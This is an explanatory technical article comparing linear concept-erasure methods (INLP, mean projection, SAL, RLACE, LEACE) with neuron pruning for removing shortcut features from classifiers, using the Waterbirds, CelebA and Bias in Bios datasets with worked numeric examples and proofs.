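# Linear concept erasure versus neuron pruning for removing shortcut features

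## What does it mean to remove a shortcut feature from a trained classifier?

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The usual example in computer vision is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds and gets much of its accuracy from the background. In its training photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of trees, so the background alone nearly always gives the correct label. Such a classifier will often label a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird.

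After training, two kinds of method can repair a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Linear concept erasure removes the directions in the network's internal activations that predict the shortcut. Neuron pruning switches off whole neurons linked to the shortcut.

Both families of methods treat a classifier as an encoder followed by one linear layer, the form that *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses. The encoder turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, the representation (X). Each number is a unit, or neuron; in a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, the whole map of activations that one filter produces. In ResNet-50, the image network used in most of the experiments on birds, the representation just before the output has 2,048 units. For each class, the final linear layer, called the head, multiplies every unit by a weight and adds up the results. The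 classifier then picks the class with the highest total. The task label (Y) is the correct answer to the task, and the shortcut label (Z) is the value of the shortcut, such as land or water. Researchers also train a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to predict Z from X. The probe is used only for measurement and plays no part in the original classifier's decisions.

### The datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the bird dataset, Waterbirds, by hand. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto ocean or lake backgrounds or onto bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the 4,795 training images about 95% of each class sits on the matching background. In the validation and test images each class is split evenly between land and water, because otherwise the rare combinations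 would be too few to measure. The same paper made a second benchmark out of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the task and gender as the shortcut. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the groups that result from combining the task label with the shortcut label:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
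|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label in both classes. In CelebA, the faces without blond hair are split almost evenly between women and men, but 94% of the blond ones are women, so the shortcut causes errors almost entirely on the 1,387 blond men. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels. Most papers leave them in so that their scores stay comparable.

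The standard text example is Bias in Bios, a dataset of 397,340 short English biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from a public crawl of the web. It covers 28 occupations, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The first sentence of each biography names the occupation, and the classifier has to predict it from the remaining text. Gender is the shortcut. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred it from the pronouns, which limits it to two values. They also tried deleting first names and gendered pronouns from the text. This reduced the difference in how the classifier treated men and women but did not eliminate it, because other words also correlate with gender. That is much of the reason researchers modify the representation instead of the input.

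### Measuring the damage

A classifier can have high average accuracy even if it relies on a shortcut. A bird classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, would correctly label the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water, or 95% of the 4,795 training images. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background, would be zero. Real networks are less extreme. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Average accuracy also depends on how common each group is. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the background-only classifier would get 50%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, and many later papers do the same.

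Work on text mostly uses the true positive rate (TPR) gap. The TPR for female surgeons is the fraction of them whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons, and the gap is that rate minus the rate for male surgeons. If the classifier recognises 70 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men, the gap for women is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that a gap in this direction makes an existing imbalance worse. If 150 of 1,000 surgeons are women, for example, the classifier finds 105 of the women and 765 of the men at these rates, so the share of women drops from 15% among actual surgeons to about 12% among those it recognised. Ravfogel and colleagues combine the gaps for all 28 occupations into one figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

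The true positive rate gap and worst-group accuracy are both computed from per-group accuracies, since the true positive rate for one gender in one occupation is the accuracy on that group. But a classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it recognises half of the female surgeons and half of the male ones, it has no gap for surgeons, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%.

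### Unreadable or unused

"Removing the shortcut" can mean two things, and papers switch between them. It can mean that nobody can recover Z from the representation any more. Ravfogel and colleagues define this as linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict Z from the representation better than by always guessing the most common value. It can also mean that the head no longer uses Z, so its prediction for a given bird stays the same regardless of the background.

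Removing a shortcut can mean that the classifier no longer uses it or that a probe can no longer read it from the representation, and neither implies the other. For example, a representation might have two units, where the first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A head with weights 1 and 0 classifies every bird correctly without using the background, but a probe trained on the same two units recovers the background perfectly.

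The reverse can also happen, where the gap remains even though gender cannot be predicted from the representation. Suppose there are 400 biographies, 100 each of male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses and female nurses, and the representation is a single unit that is either on or off. The unit is on for 90 of the male surgeons, 70 of the female surgeons, 10 of the male nurses and 30 of the female nurses. It is therefore on for 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women, so no probe of any kind can predict gender from it better than chance. Yet a head that predicts "surgeon" whenever the unit is on still has the gap of −0.20 from the example above.

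Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, pointing out that a dataset can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender can still be predicted among the nurses alone. This is conditional leakage, meaning information about Z that survives among examples with the same task label. To address it, they train each probe on a single, randomly chosen occupation. They also claim that a head trained only on guarded vectors cannot take gender into account, but the example shows that this may achieve little. The head labels equal numbers of men and women as surgeons, yet it correctly identifies a smaller share of the women who are surgeons than of the men who are. Both worst-group accuracy and the TPR gap measure this failure.

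*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that a model may not use a property even when a probe can read it. The study erased one grammatical property at a time from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured the effect on word-prediction accuracy. A linear probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always guessing the same answer, yet erasing this property moved word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Parts of speech were just as readable, but erasing a coarse version of them cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the loss came from the specific information erased. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the harm done by removal.

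"Unused" may be too strong a word here. In the *Amnesic probing* experiments where BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Whether a model uses a property depends on the layer and the task. The method also assumes that erasure removes the property and nothing else, a condition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states explicitly. The survey compares the method with activation patching, which copies part of one input's activations into another's and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Erasure tests whether the model needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

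### One vector, two maps

Erasure and pruning look like different kinds of surgery, but both are linear maps on the same vector. In its simplest form, erasure takes a direction v of length 1 that predicts the shortcut, measures how far X extends along it, and subtracts that part:

X′ = X − (v · X) v

To remove several directions, one stacks them as the columns of a matrix V and multiplies X by I − VVᵀ, the form used in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024). Methods such as INLP (iterative nullspace projection) and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) differ in how they find the directions and in the exact form of the projection. Pruning sets chosen entries of X to zero. Deleting a unit is therefore the same projection with v pointing along a single coordinate axis. This limits pruning to 2,048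 possible directions in a ResNet-50, while erasure can remove any direction in the space.

A small example shows how pruning can leave part of a shortcut in place because it can only zero individual units. Suppose two units have activations X = (2, 1), the background lies along v = (0.6, 0.8), and the bird lies along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The background component is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the bird component is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. Erasing v gives (0.8, −0.6), which changes both units but reduces the background component to zero and leaves the bird component at 1.0. Pruning the second unit, which has the larger weight in v, gives (2, 0), which reduces the background component only to 1.2 and changes the bird component to 1.6. If the background lay exactly along the second axis, erasure and pruning the second unit would give the same result.

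The example makes erasure easier in one respect, because the true direction v is given. In practice, we have to estimate v from data in which Y and Z are correlated, and the estimate tends to capture some task information too. For example, Holstege and colleagues describe a classifier that infers a grassland background from a cow's horns.

### What happens to the head

After linear erasure or neuron pruning, one can leave the classifier's head unchanged (frozen) or retrain it on the altered vectors (refitted). Papers do not always make this choice prominent.

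If the head is frozen, projecting the representation is equivalent to editing the head. With weight matrix W and projection P, W(PX) = (WP)X, so one could leave the representation alone and replace W with WP. Ravfogel and colleagues use this identity to see how their method changed a classifier that works on word counts. The words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", along with some that had no evident tie to gender. Freezing the head is the right choice for finding out what the original classifier relied on, which is why Elazar and colleagues keep BERT's word-prediction layer fixed in their main test. Retraining the head is better for getting the best classifier from what remains, because the old weights were fitted to the unprojected vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues do this after erasure, and Holstege and colleagues train a new linear classifier on the projected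 vectors.

Refitting the head can restore a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose that two units both carry the background and that the trained head gives each a weight of 0.5. Deleting one unit while keeping the head halves the head's reliance on the background. But if the head is then retrained on the same skewed photographs, it can put the missing weight on the remaining unit, which still predicts the label 95% of the time. A repair may therefore look good with a frozen head and fail with a refitted one. The result also depends on how the head is refitted. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted all their linear heads for Waterbirds with one deterministic optimiser and no regularisation. They warn that stochastic gradient descent, especially if stopped early, can produce very different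 heads on the same representation, some with better worst-group accuracy.

### Retraining the head and removing nothing

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that often nothing has to be removed from the representation. They trained a ResNet-50 on their own version of Waterbirds, with the usual 95% correlation, and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they showed the same network the test birds on a plain grey background, it rose to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise birds well enough, but its head gave too much weight to the background.

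Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, discards the head and fits a new one on data in which every group is equally large. In such data the background does not predict the label, so using it would not make the new head more accurate. The procedure keeps every example of the smallest group and draws the same number from each of the others. On the Waterbirds validation set, where the smallest groups have 133 images each, that leaves 532 images to fit the weights of 2,048 units. Because this is so few, Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and they average the heads from ten random draws. A zero weight in one of these heads has the same effect on that head as deleting the unit, so the method includes a little pruning. The representation is unchanged, however, so a probe can still find the background in it, and another head later fitted on skewed photographs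 may use the shortcut again.

Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining a classifier's last layer, or head, works. They first suspected the geometry of the trained features, but their tests didn't support this. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the original training set and in the data used to retrain the head. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original set, so most of the benefit comes from the balance of the data. Likewise, when an erasure or pruning experiment ends by refitting the head on balanced examples, part of its gain, possibly all of it, would have come from the refit alone. The only way to tell is to fit a head on the same examples with the representation left intact.

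## How do projection methods erase a feature?

Projection methods subtract one or more directions from the representation, and they differ mainly in which directions they choose. The obvious choice is the weight vector of a probe that predicts the shortcut, but this is often a poor one. A small example shows why, using four points that Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, chose to illustrate a related problem. Suppose a representation has two units. Unit 1 is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Unit 2 is the sum of the bird's value and the background's value, where water counts as +1 and land as −1. There are four photographs, one of each combination:

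- waterbird on water: (1, 2)
- waterbird on land: (1, 0)
- landbird on water: (−1, 0)
- landbird on land: (−1, −2)

Bird and background are uncorrelated here, so an ideal method could remove all of the background and keep all of the bird.

### INLP

INLP, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts by training an ordinary linear probe for Z. If Z has two values, the probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold. It predicts "water" when w · X is above the threshold and "land" otherwise. The nullspace of the probe is the set of vectors for which w · X = 0, and INLP moves every representation to the nearest point in it:

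P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw),  X′ = PX

Now w · X′ is zero for every photograph, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. INLP then trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

In the example, unit 2 minus unit 1 is exactly the background, so the first probe has w = (−1, 1) and makes no mistakes. Projecting out w replaces both units with their average, which is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for the four photographs in the order above. The background is still partly readable, because a threshold at 1 classifies three of the four correctly, so INLP needs a second round. Only one direction is left, and removing it sets both units to zero in every photograph, which erases the information about the bird as well as the background.

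The first round fails because w, the best direction for reading the background, differs from the direction in which the background changes the representation. Moving a bird from land to water adds 2 to unit 2 and leaves unit 1 unchanged. The probe gives unit 1 a negative weight only to cancel the bird's contribution to unit 2. After the projection, the same move adds 1 to both units, so the background now affects unit 1 as well.

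*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem geometrically for support vector machines (SVMs), the kind of linear classifier that INLP often uses. An SVM places its boundary to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. If the classes are separable, only the points at the edges of this gap determine w. Projecting along w closes the gap, so the classes are no longer perfectly separable, but most of the other points may still be easy to tell apart.

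With a binary Z, each round of INLP removes one dimension, so if the representations originally span r dimensions, at least r − n remain after n rounds. Each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because gradient descent starts from zero and adds multiples of the training vectors. The previous projections have already made those training vectors perpendicular to the earlier weight vectors. Later rounds therefore never put back what an earlier one removed, and the product of all the projections is itself a projection. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues recompute the combined projection from the stored weight vectors, since multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors.

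They ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds would have lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", only lowered it to 80.7%. For the biographies, they trained between 100 and 300 probes, depending on the representation. They describe the number of rounds as somewhat arbitrary. They also prove that one round changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between the vectors' components along w, though these changes can add up over 300 rounds.

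### Removing the difference in means

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection, which computes the mean representation for each value of Z and projects out the direction of the difference δ between the two means. In the example, the mean is (0, 1) for water and (0, −1) for land, so δ = (0, 2). Projecting out this direction sets unit 2 to zero and leaves unit 1 unchanged, which encodes the bird and nothing about the background.

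When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments, a single mean projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender, while by their count INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. INLP made distances between word vectors agree better with human judgements of similarity, but adding random projections after the mean projection did the same, so the improvement had little to do with gender.

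*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which can handle shortcuts with more than two values. SAL uses the cross-covariance matrix C, whose (i, j) entry is the covariance between unit i and the j-th component of Z. A singular value decomposition of C gives perpendicular directions in the representation. The first covaries most strongly with Z, and each later one covaries most strongly among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. SAL removes the first k directions, where k is at most the rank of C. Shao and colleagues choose k by finding where the singular values become small compared with the largest one.

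For a binary Z, C is a single column proportional to δ, so SAL and mean projection are the same method. But in Shao and colleagues' test on GloVe, removing one direction did not reduce a linear classifier's accuracy, while removing two reduced it to 50.2%. This is probably because the representations were not centred, although the theory assumes they have a mean of zero. Without centring, and with one column of C for each gender, the columns hold the two class means instead of their difference, so two directions must be removed.

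Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) treats the problem as a game. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fix the number k of dimensions to remove and then look for the projection P that makes the best linear predictor as bad as possible:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here xₙ and zₙ are the representation and shortcut label of example n, and θ is the predictor's weight vector. INLP solves only the predictor's half of this game, then removes the best predictor's direction. For linear regression on centred data, the game has an exact solution with k = 1. The direction to remove is Xᵀz, where X is the matrix of all representations and z is the column of labels. This is again the covariance between the representation and the shortcut. With a least-squares probe, INLP's first step would instead remove (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz. In the example,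 the two directions are (0, 1) and (−1, 1), respectively.

For classification losses there is no such formula, so RLACE searches for P by gradient descent. This search is difficult because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore enlarge the set to include all such averages. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, contains the symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. The algorithm updates the predictor to improve it, then changes P to make the predictor worse, and then moves P to the nearest point in the Fantope.

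### Equal means and linear guardedness

Mean projection works because of a general theorem, which Belrose and colleagues proved. Suppose Z has k possible values. A linear predictor AX + b gives a score to each value, and a loss function L measures how far the scores are from the true answer. The theorem covers every nonnegative loss that is convex in the scores, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The following conditions are equivalent:

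- For every such loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor, which ignores X.
- The mean representation is the same for every value of Z, so E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for all j.
- Every unit has zero covariance with every component of Z, so C = 0.

Belrose and colleagues use the first condition as their definition of linear guardedness.

To prove that equal means imply guardedness, take any linear predictor and consider the examples with one particular value of Z. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function evaluated at the average. Replacing each representation by the mean for its value of Z therefore cannot increase the expected loss:

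E[L(AX + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(A·E[X | Z] + b, Z)] = E[L(A·E[X] + b, Z)]

The equality holds because the means are all the same. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that always outputs A·E[X] + b. So for every linear predictor there is a constant one that is at least as good.

For the other direction, suppose that the best constant predictor is optimal for cross-entropy. It gives each value j a probability equal to its frequency, pⱼ. If it is optimal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights A must be zero at A = 0. For the row of A that produces the score of value j, this derivative is

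E[(pⱼ − 1{Z = j}) X] = pⱼ (E[X] − E[X | Z = j])

where 1{Z = j} is 1 if Z has the value j and 0 otherwise. Since pⱼ is positive, the derivative can be zero only if the mean for value j equals the overall mean. The link to covariance is then a one-line calculation, because the covariance of unit i with the indicator of value j is pⱼ (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

The theorem is about loss, and a classifier can still be more accurate than a constant guess when the means are equal. For example, suppose a unit is 1 for nine of ten photographs with water backgrounds, −9 for the tenth, and 0 for all ten with land backgrounds. Both means are zero, so the unit guards the background in Belrose and colleagues' sense. But a threshold at 0.5 labels 19 of the 20 photographs correctly, so the unit fails the INLP paper's older definition, which is about accuracy.

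Haghighatkhah and colleagues knew that outliers can shift a mean in this way. As an alternative, they propose projecting along the difference between two Tukey medians, which generalise the median to many dimensions, and they prove a lower bound on the number of errors any linear classifier must then make. Computing these medians takes too much computation for representations with hundreds of dimensions, so they tested only the version with means.

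### What the projection has to remove

Suppose we edit X linearly, replacing it with PX + b for some matrix P and constant vector b. The constant does not affect covariances, so the new cross-covariance is PC. By the theorem, the edited representation is linearly guarded if and only if PC = 0, which means that every column of C must lie in the kernel of P, the set of vectors that P sends to zero.

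The condition also determines how many dimensions erasure has to remove. The indicators for the k values of Z always add up to 1, and nothing covaries with a constant, so the columns of C add up to zero. The rank of C is therefore at most k − 1, and erasing a binary shortcut removes only one dimension, however many units carry it. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, which had 18 categories, from BERT's representations by removing 17 dimensions. In the same experiment, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. INLP has to continue until the directions it has removed happen to span the columns of C, which takes both rounds in the bird example.

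Neuron pruning multiplies each unit by either 0 or 1, so it satisfies PC = 0 only if it deletes every unit whose mean differs at all between the two backgrounds. In a trained network, that could easily be nearly every unit. Pruning can still reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, but it can rarely guarantee linear guardedness without deleting most of the representation.

### LEACE

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE picks the edit that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new vectors. Belrose and colleagues show that the answer is

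r(x) = x − S⁻¹QS(x − μ)

where μ is the mean representation, S is the whitening matrix, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of SC. The whitening matrix is Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ of the units. If some directions have no variance, Σ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean and whitens the vector. Whitening rescales and mixes the units so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Q keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along the directions that covary with Z. Then S⁻¹ converts this part back to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from x.

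Whitening matters because perpendicular directions can be correlated in the original coordinates. In the bird example, units 1 and 2 are perpendicular, but both encode the bird, so unit 1 partly predicts unit 2. Mean projection doesn't account for this correlation and sets unit 2 to zero. LEACE keeps the part of unit 2 that unit 1 can predict, which is the part that encodes the bird.

For a binary Z and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

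r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ,  where w = Σ⁻¹δ

The vector w is the direction a least-squares probe would use to read the shortcut, so INLP with such a probe would remove it in the first round. Mean projection measures and subtracts along δ, and INLP does both along w, whereas LEACE measures along w and subtracts along δ.

In the example w is proportional to (−1, 1) and δ = (0, 2), so LEACE reads the background as unit 2 minus unit 1 and subtracts it from unit 2:

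| Photograph | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| waterbird on land | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| landbird on water | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| landbird on land | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

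Mean projection and LEACE both erase the background completely, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

LEACE is an oblique projection. Like any projection, it gives the same result applied twice as applied once, but it moves points at a slant to the subspace where they land, called the range, instead of perpendicular to it. Linear guardedness fixes only the kernel, so an oblique projection can use whichever range requires the smallest change, while an orthogonal projection has to use the range perpendicular to its kernel. This is consistent with the fact, which Ravfogel and colleagues cite in support of INLP, that an orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point of a subspace, because that fact applies once the subspace has been chosen.

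The same edit is also the smallest however the squared distance weights the units. For each unit, LEACE finds the linear combination of all the units that is closest to the original unit and has no covariance with Z. These problems are separate, so weighting one unit more than another does not change any of the solutions.

The choice of range matters most when the head is frozen. Suppose the head uses only unit 2 and predicts "waterbird" when it is positive. After mean projection, unit 2 is always zero, so the head gives every photograph the same prediction. After LEACE, it classifies all four photographs correctly. If the head is refitted, this difference can disappear. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions after fitting a new linear head without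 regularisation, provided the loss has a unique minimum. Mean projection, full-rank SAL and LEACE have the same kernel. With regularisation the predictions generally differ, and Holstege et al. choose the range to preserve the covariance with the task label.

### What fitting requires

Fitting LEACE means computing μ, Σ and C from a set of representations and their shortcut labels. The method doesn't use the task label or the head. It needs no training loop, and the three statistics can be updated batch by batch without storing the activations. In a test on removing gender from BERT's representations of biographies, Belrose and colleagues found LEACE about 100 times faster than RLACE. LEACE reduced a gender probe to chance accuracy by removing one dimension, and RLACE came close.

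Σ can be hard to estimate because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries for the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50, while Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images. Mean projection needs only the two class means. With either method, the class means after projection are exactly equal only on the data used for fitting and will differ slightly on new photographs.

Once fitted, LEACE can be applied to new inputs without their shortcut labels. If those labels are available at test time, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make a smaller edit. For each example, it subtracts the mean representation for that example's value of Z and adds back the overall mean. In the bird example, this gives the same vectors as ordinary LEACE because the background can be predicted perfectly from the two units. When the prediction is imperfect, ordinary LEACE changes the representation more than Oracle LEACE does.

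### Erasing at every layer

Each of these methods edits one layer, but a deep network may carry the same information in many. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it to all the data, passes the edited activations to the second layer, fits a new eraser there, and so on. Editing one layer changes the activations in all the later ones, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited network could leave some of the concept in place.

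Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of text (words or pieces of words) and used the same number for testing. They measured how many bits each model needed to predict one byte of text, so lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. They conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information, and that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance.

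Even LEACE probably exaggerates how much some models depend on part-of-speech information. Scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, higher than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that predictor, so some of the harm must come from feeding later layers activations unlike any in training.

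Oblique projections can make vectors longer. In the bird example, LEACE turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). During scrubbing, this growth sometimes compounded over many layers until the network produced invalid numbers. The fix was to mix LEACE with SAL's orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, in a proportion that keeps the total variance from growing. Any such mixture still satisfies PC = 0 because both projections do.

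### Steering as erasure

The same mathematics applies to steering, which means editing a generative model's activations while it produces text or images. A common way to suppress a concept is to compute the difference s between the mean activations with and without it, then replace each activation h with h − (h · s)s. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this edit is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean and identity covariance. Whitening then has no effect, so the directions w and δ are the same.

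The formula works only if s is normalised to length 1, a step that Gaintseva and colleagues list as optional. If s had length 2, the edit would subtract four times the component along s, leaving the concept reversed and three times as strong. Real activations are rarely centred or uncorrelated. On such activations, the edit with a unit-length s is mean projection. It still equalises the two means, so the concept is linearly guarded, but it usually changes the activations more than LEACE would.

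## How are the units behind a shortcut found and deleted?

Pruning can only remove whole units, so the main problem is deciding which ones to delete. Most methods score every unit for its link to the shortcut, choose how many to delete, replace those units' activations with a constant, and then either keep the trained head or fit a new one. Engineers also prune networks to make them smaller and faster, but then they look for the units that matter least, whereas a shortcut causes errors through units that strongly affect the prediction.

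### Zero or the mean

The constant is usually zero but can also be the unit's average activation. Either choice removes everything the unit encodes, because a constant carries no information about the input. With a frozen head, however, the two choices can give very different predictions. Fixing unit i at c changes its contribution to a class's score from wᵢXᵢ to wᵢc, where wᵢ is the head's weight on that unit, and the new score may fall on the wrong side of the head's learned threshold.

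For example, suppose unit 1 is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and unit 2 is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. The trained head adds the two units and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is above 1.2, so it misses every waterbird on land. Setting unit 2 to zero leaves sums of 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, so the head labels every photograph as a landbird. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,241 of the 4,795 images have water backgrounds, so the mean of unit 2 is 0.26. Setting unit 2 to this mean gives sums of 1.26 and 0.26, and the head classifies every bird correctly. The result can also depend on which images supply the mean. If the threshold were 1.3, the training mean would fail too, but the mean over an even mix of backgrounds, 0.5, would work.

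Refitting the head removes the difference. A unit fixed at c adds the same amount to every score, and the new head can cancel it by changing its intercept, as long as the fitting procedure doesn't penalise the intercept. In the example, a head refitted after zeroing would move its threshold to between 0 and 1. For units in earlier layers, the choice of c still matters if the later layers stay frozen.

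Erasure involves the same choice between zero and the mean. Simple projection can shift the average representation, as setting a unit to zero can, whereas LEACE preserves the average, as setting a unit to its mean does.

### Attribution to the bird or the background

Darbinyan and colleagues score a unit by the part of the image that influences it. They use integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to an activation by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. This produces a map aᵢ of attributions for unit i. A mask m is 1 on the pixels of the bird and 0 elsewhere. The score for one image x is

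sᵢ(x) = Σ m|aᵢ| / Σ m − Σ (1 − m)|aᵢ| / Σ (1 − m)

where the sums run over pixels. The first term is the average attribution to the bird and the second is the average attribution to the background. Averaging sᵢ(x) over the training images gives the unit's score. Darbinyan and colleagues call it "spuriousness", although a high value means that the unit responds mainly to the bird. They keep the N units with the highest scores, delete the others and refit the head.

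Dividing by the area of each region stops a large background from dominating the score. But the score doesn't correct for how strongly a unit responds overall. A unit with average attributions of 0.30 to the bird and 0.20 to the background scores 0.10. A unit with 0.05 to the bird and 0 to the background scores only 0.05, even though it doesn't respond to the background. The rule also depends on the shortcut and the task occupying different pixels. That assumption is reasonable for birds pasted onto landscapes, but in CelebA the hair that determines the task label can also reveal the person's gender.

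### Gradient size and the memorization study

Another way to score a unit is by how sensitive one group's loss is to it. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied this idea to all the channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For channel i and group j, the score is

gᵢⱼ = ‖∂Lⱼ / ∂zᵢ‖

where zᵢ is the channel's vector of weights and Lⱼ is the loss on group j. They also tried a simpler score, the length of zᵢ itself, which is the same for every group. The two rules tend to agree, and many channels in the top 0.01% by one measure were in the top 5% by the other.

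They set the weights of the top one, two or three channels to zero, left the rest of the network frozen, and measured the change in accuracy on the training images. With the gradient rule, the largest change was 11.96 percentage points in a minority group (landbirds on water or waterbirds on land), after zeroing two channels, and 2.15 points in a majority group, after zeroing three. On CelebA, zeroing one channel changed accuracy by 10.24 points on blond men and by at most 4.85 points on any other group.

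You and colleagues conclude that a few channels memorize the minority examples, while the network as a whole handles the majority. They compared training and test accuracy to check this. The table shows the changes, without their signs, after zeroing the three channels with the largest weights:

| Group | Training accuracy before | Test accuracy before | Change in training | Change in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
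| landbird on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| landbird on water | 47.83% | 35.68% | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| waterbird on land | 69.64% | 56.98% | 10.72 | 0.31 |
| waterbird on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The waterbirds on land fit the memorization account, since their training accuracy changed far more than their test accuracy. But that group has only 56 training images, so the 10.72-point change in training accuracy amounts to six photographs. For landbirds on water, test accuracy changed more than training accuracy. The network also classified fewer than half of these landbirds correctly in training, so it can't have memorized most of them.

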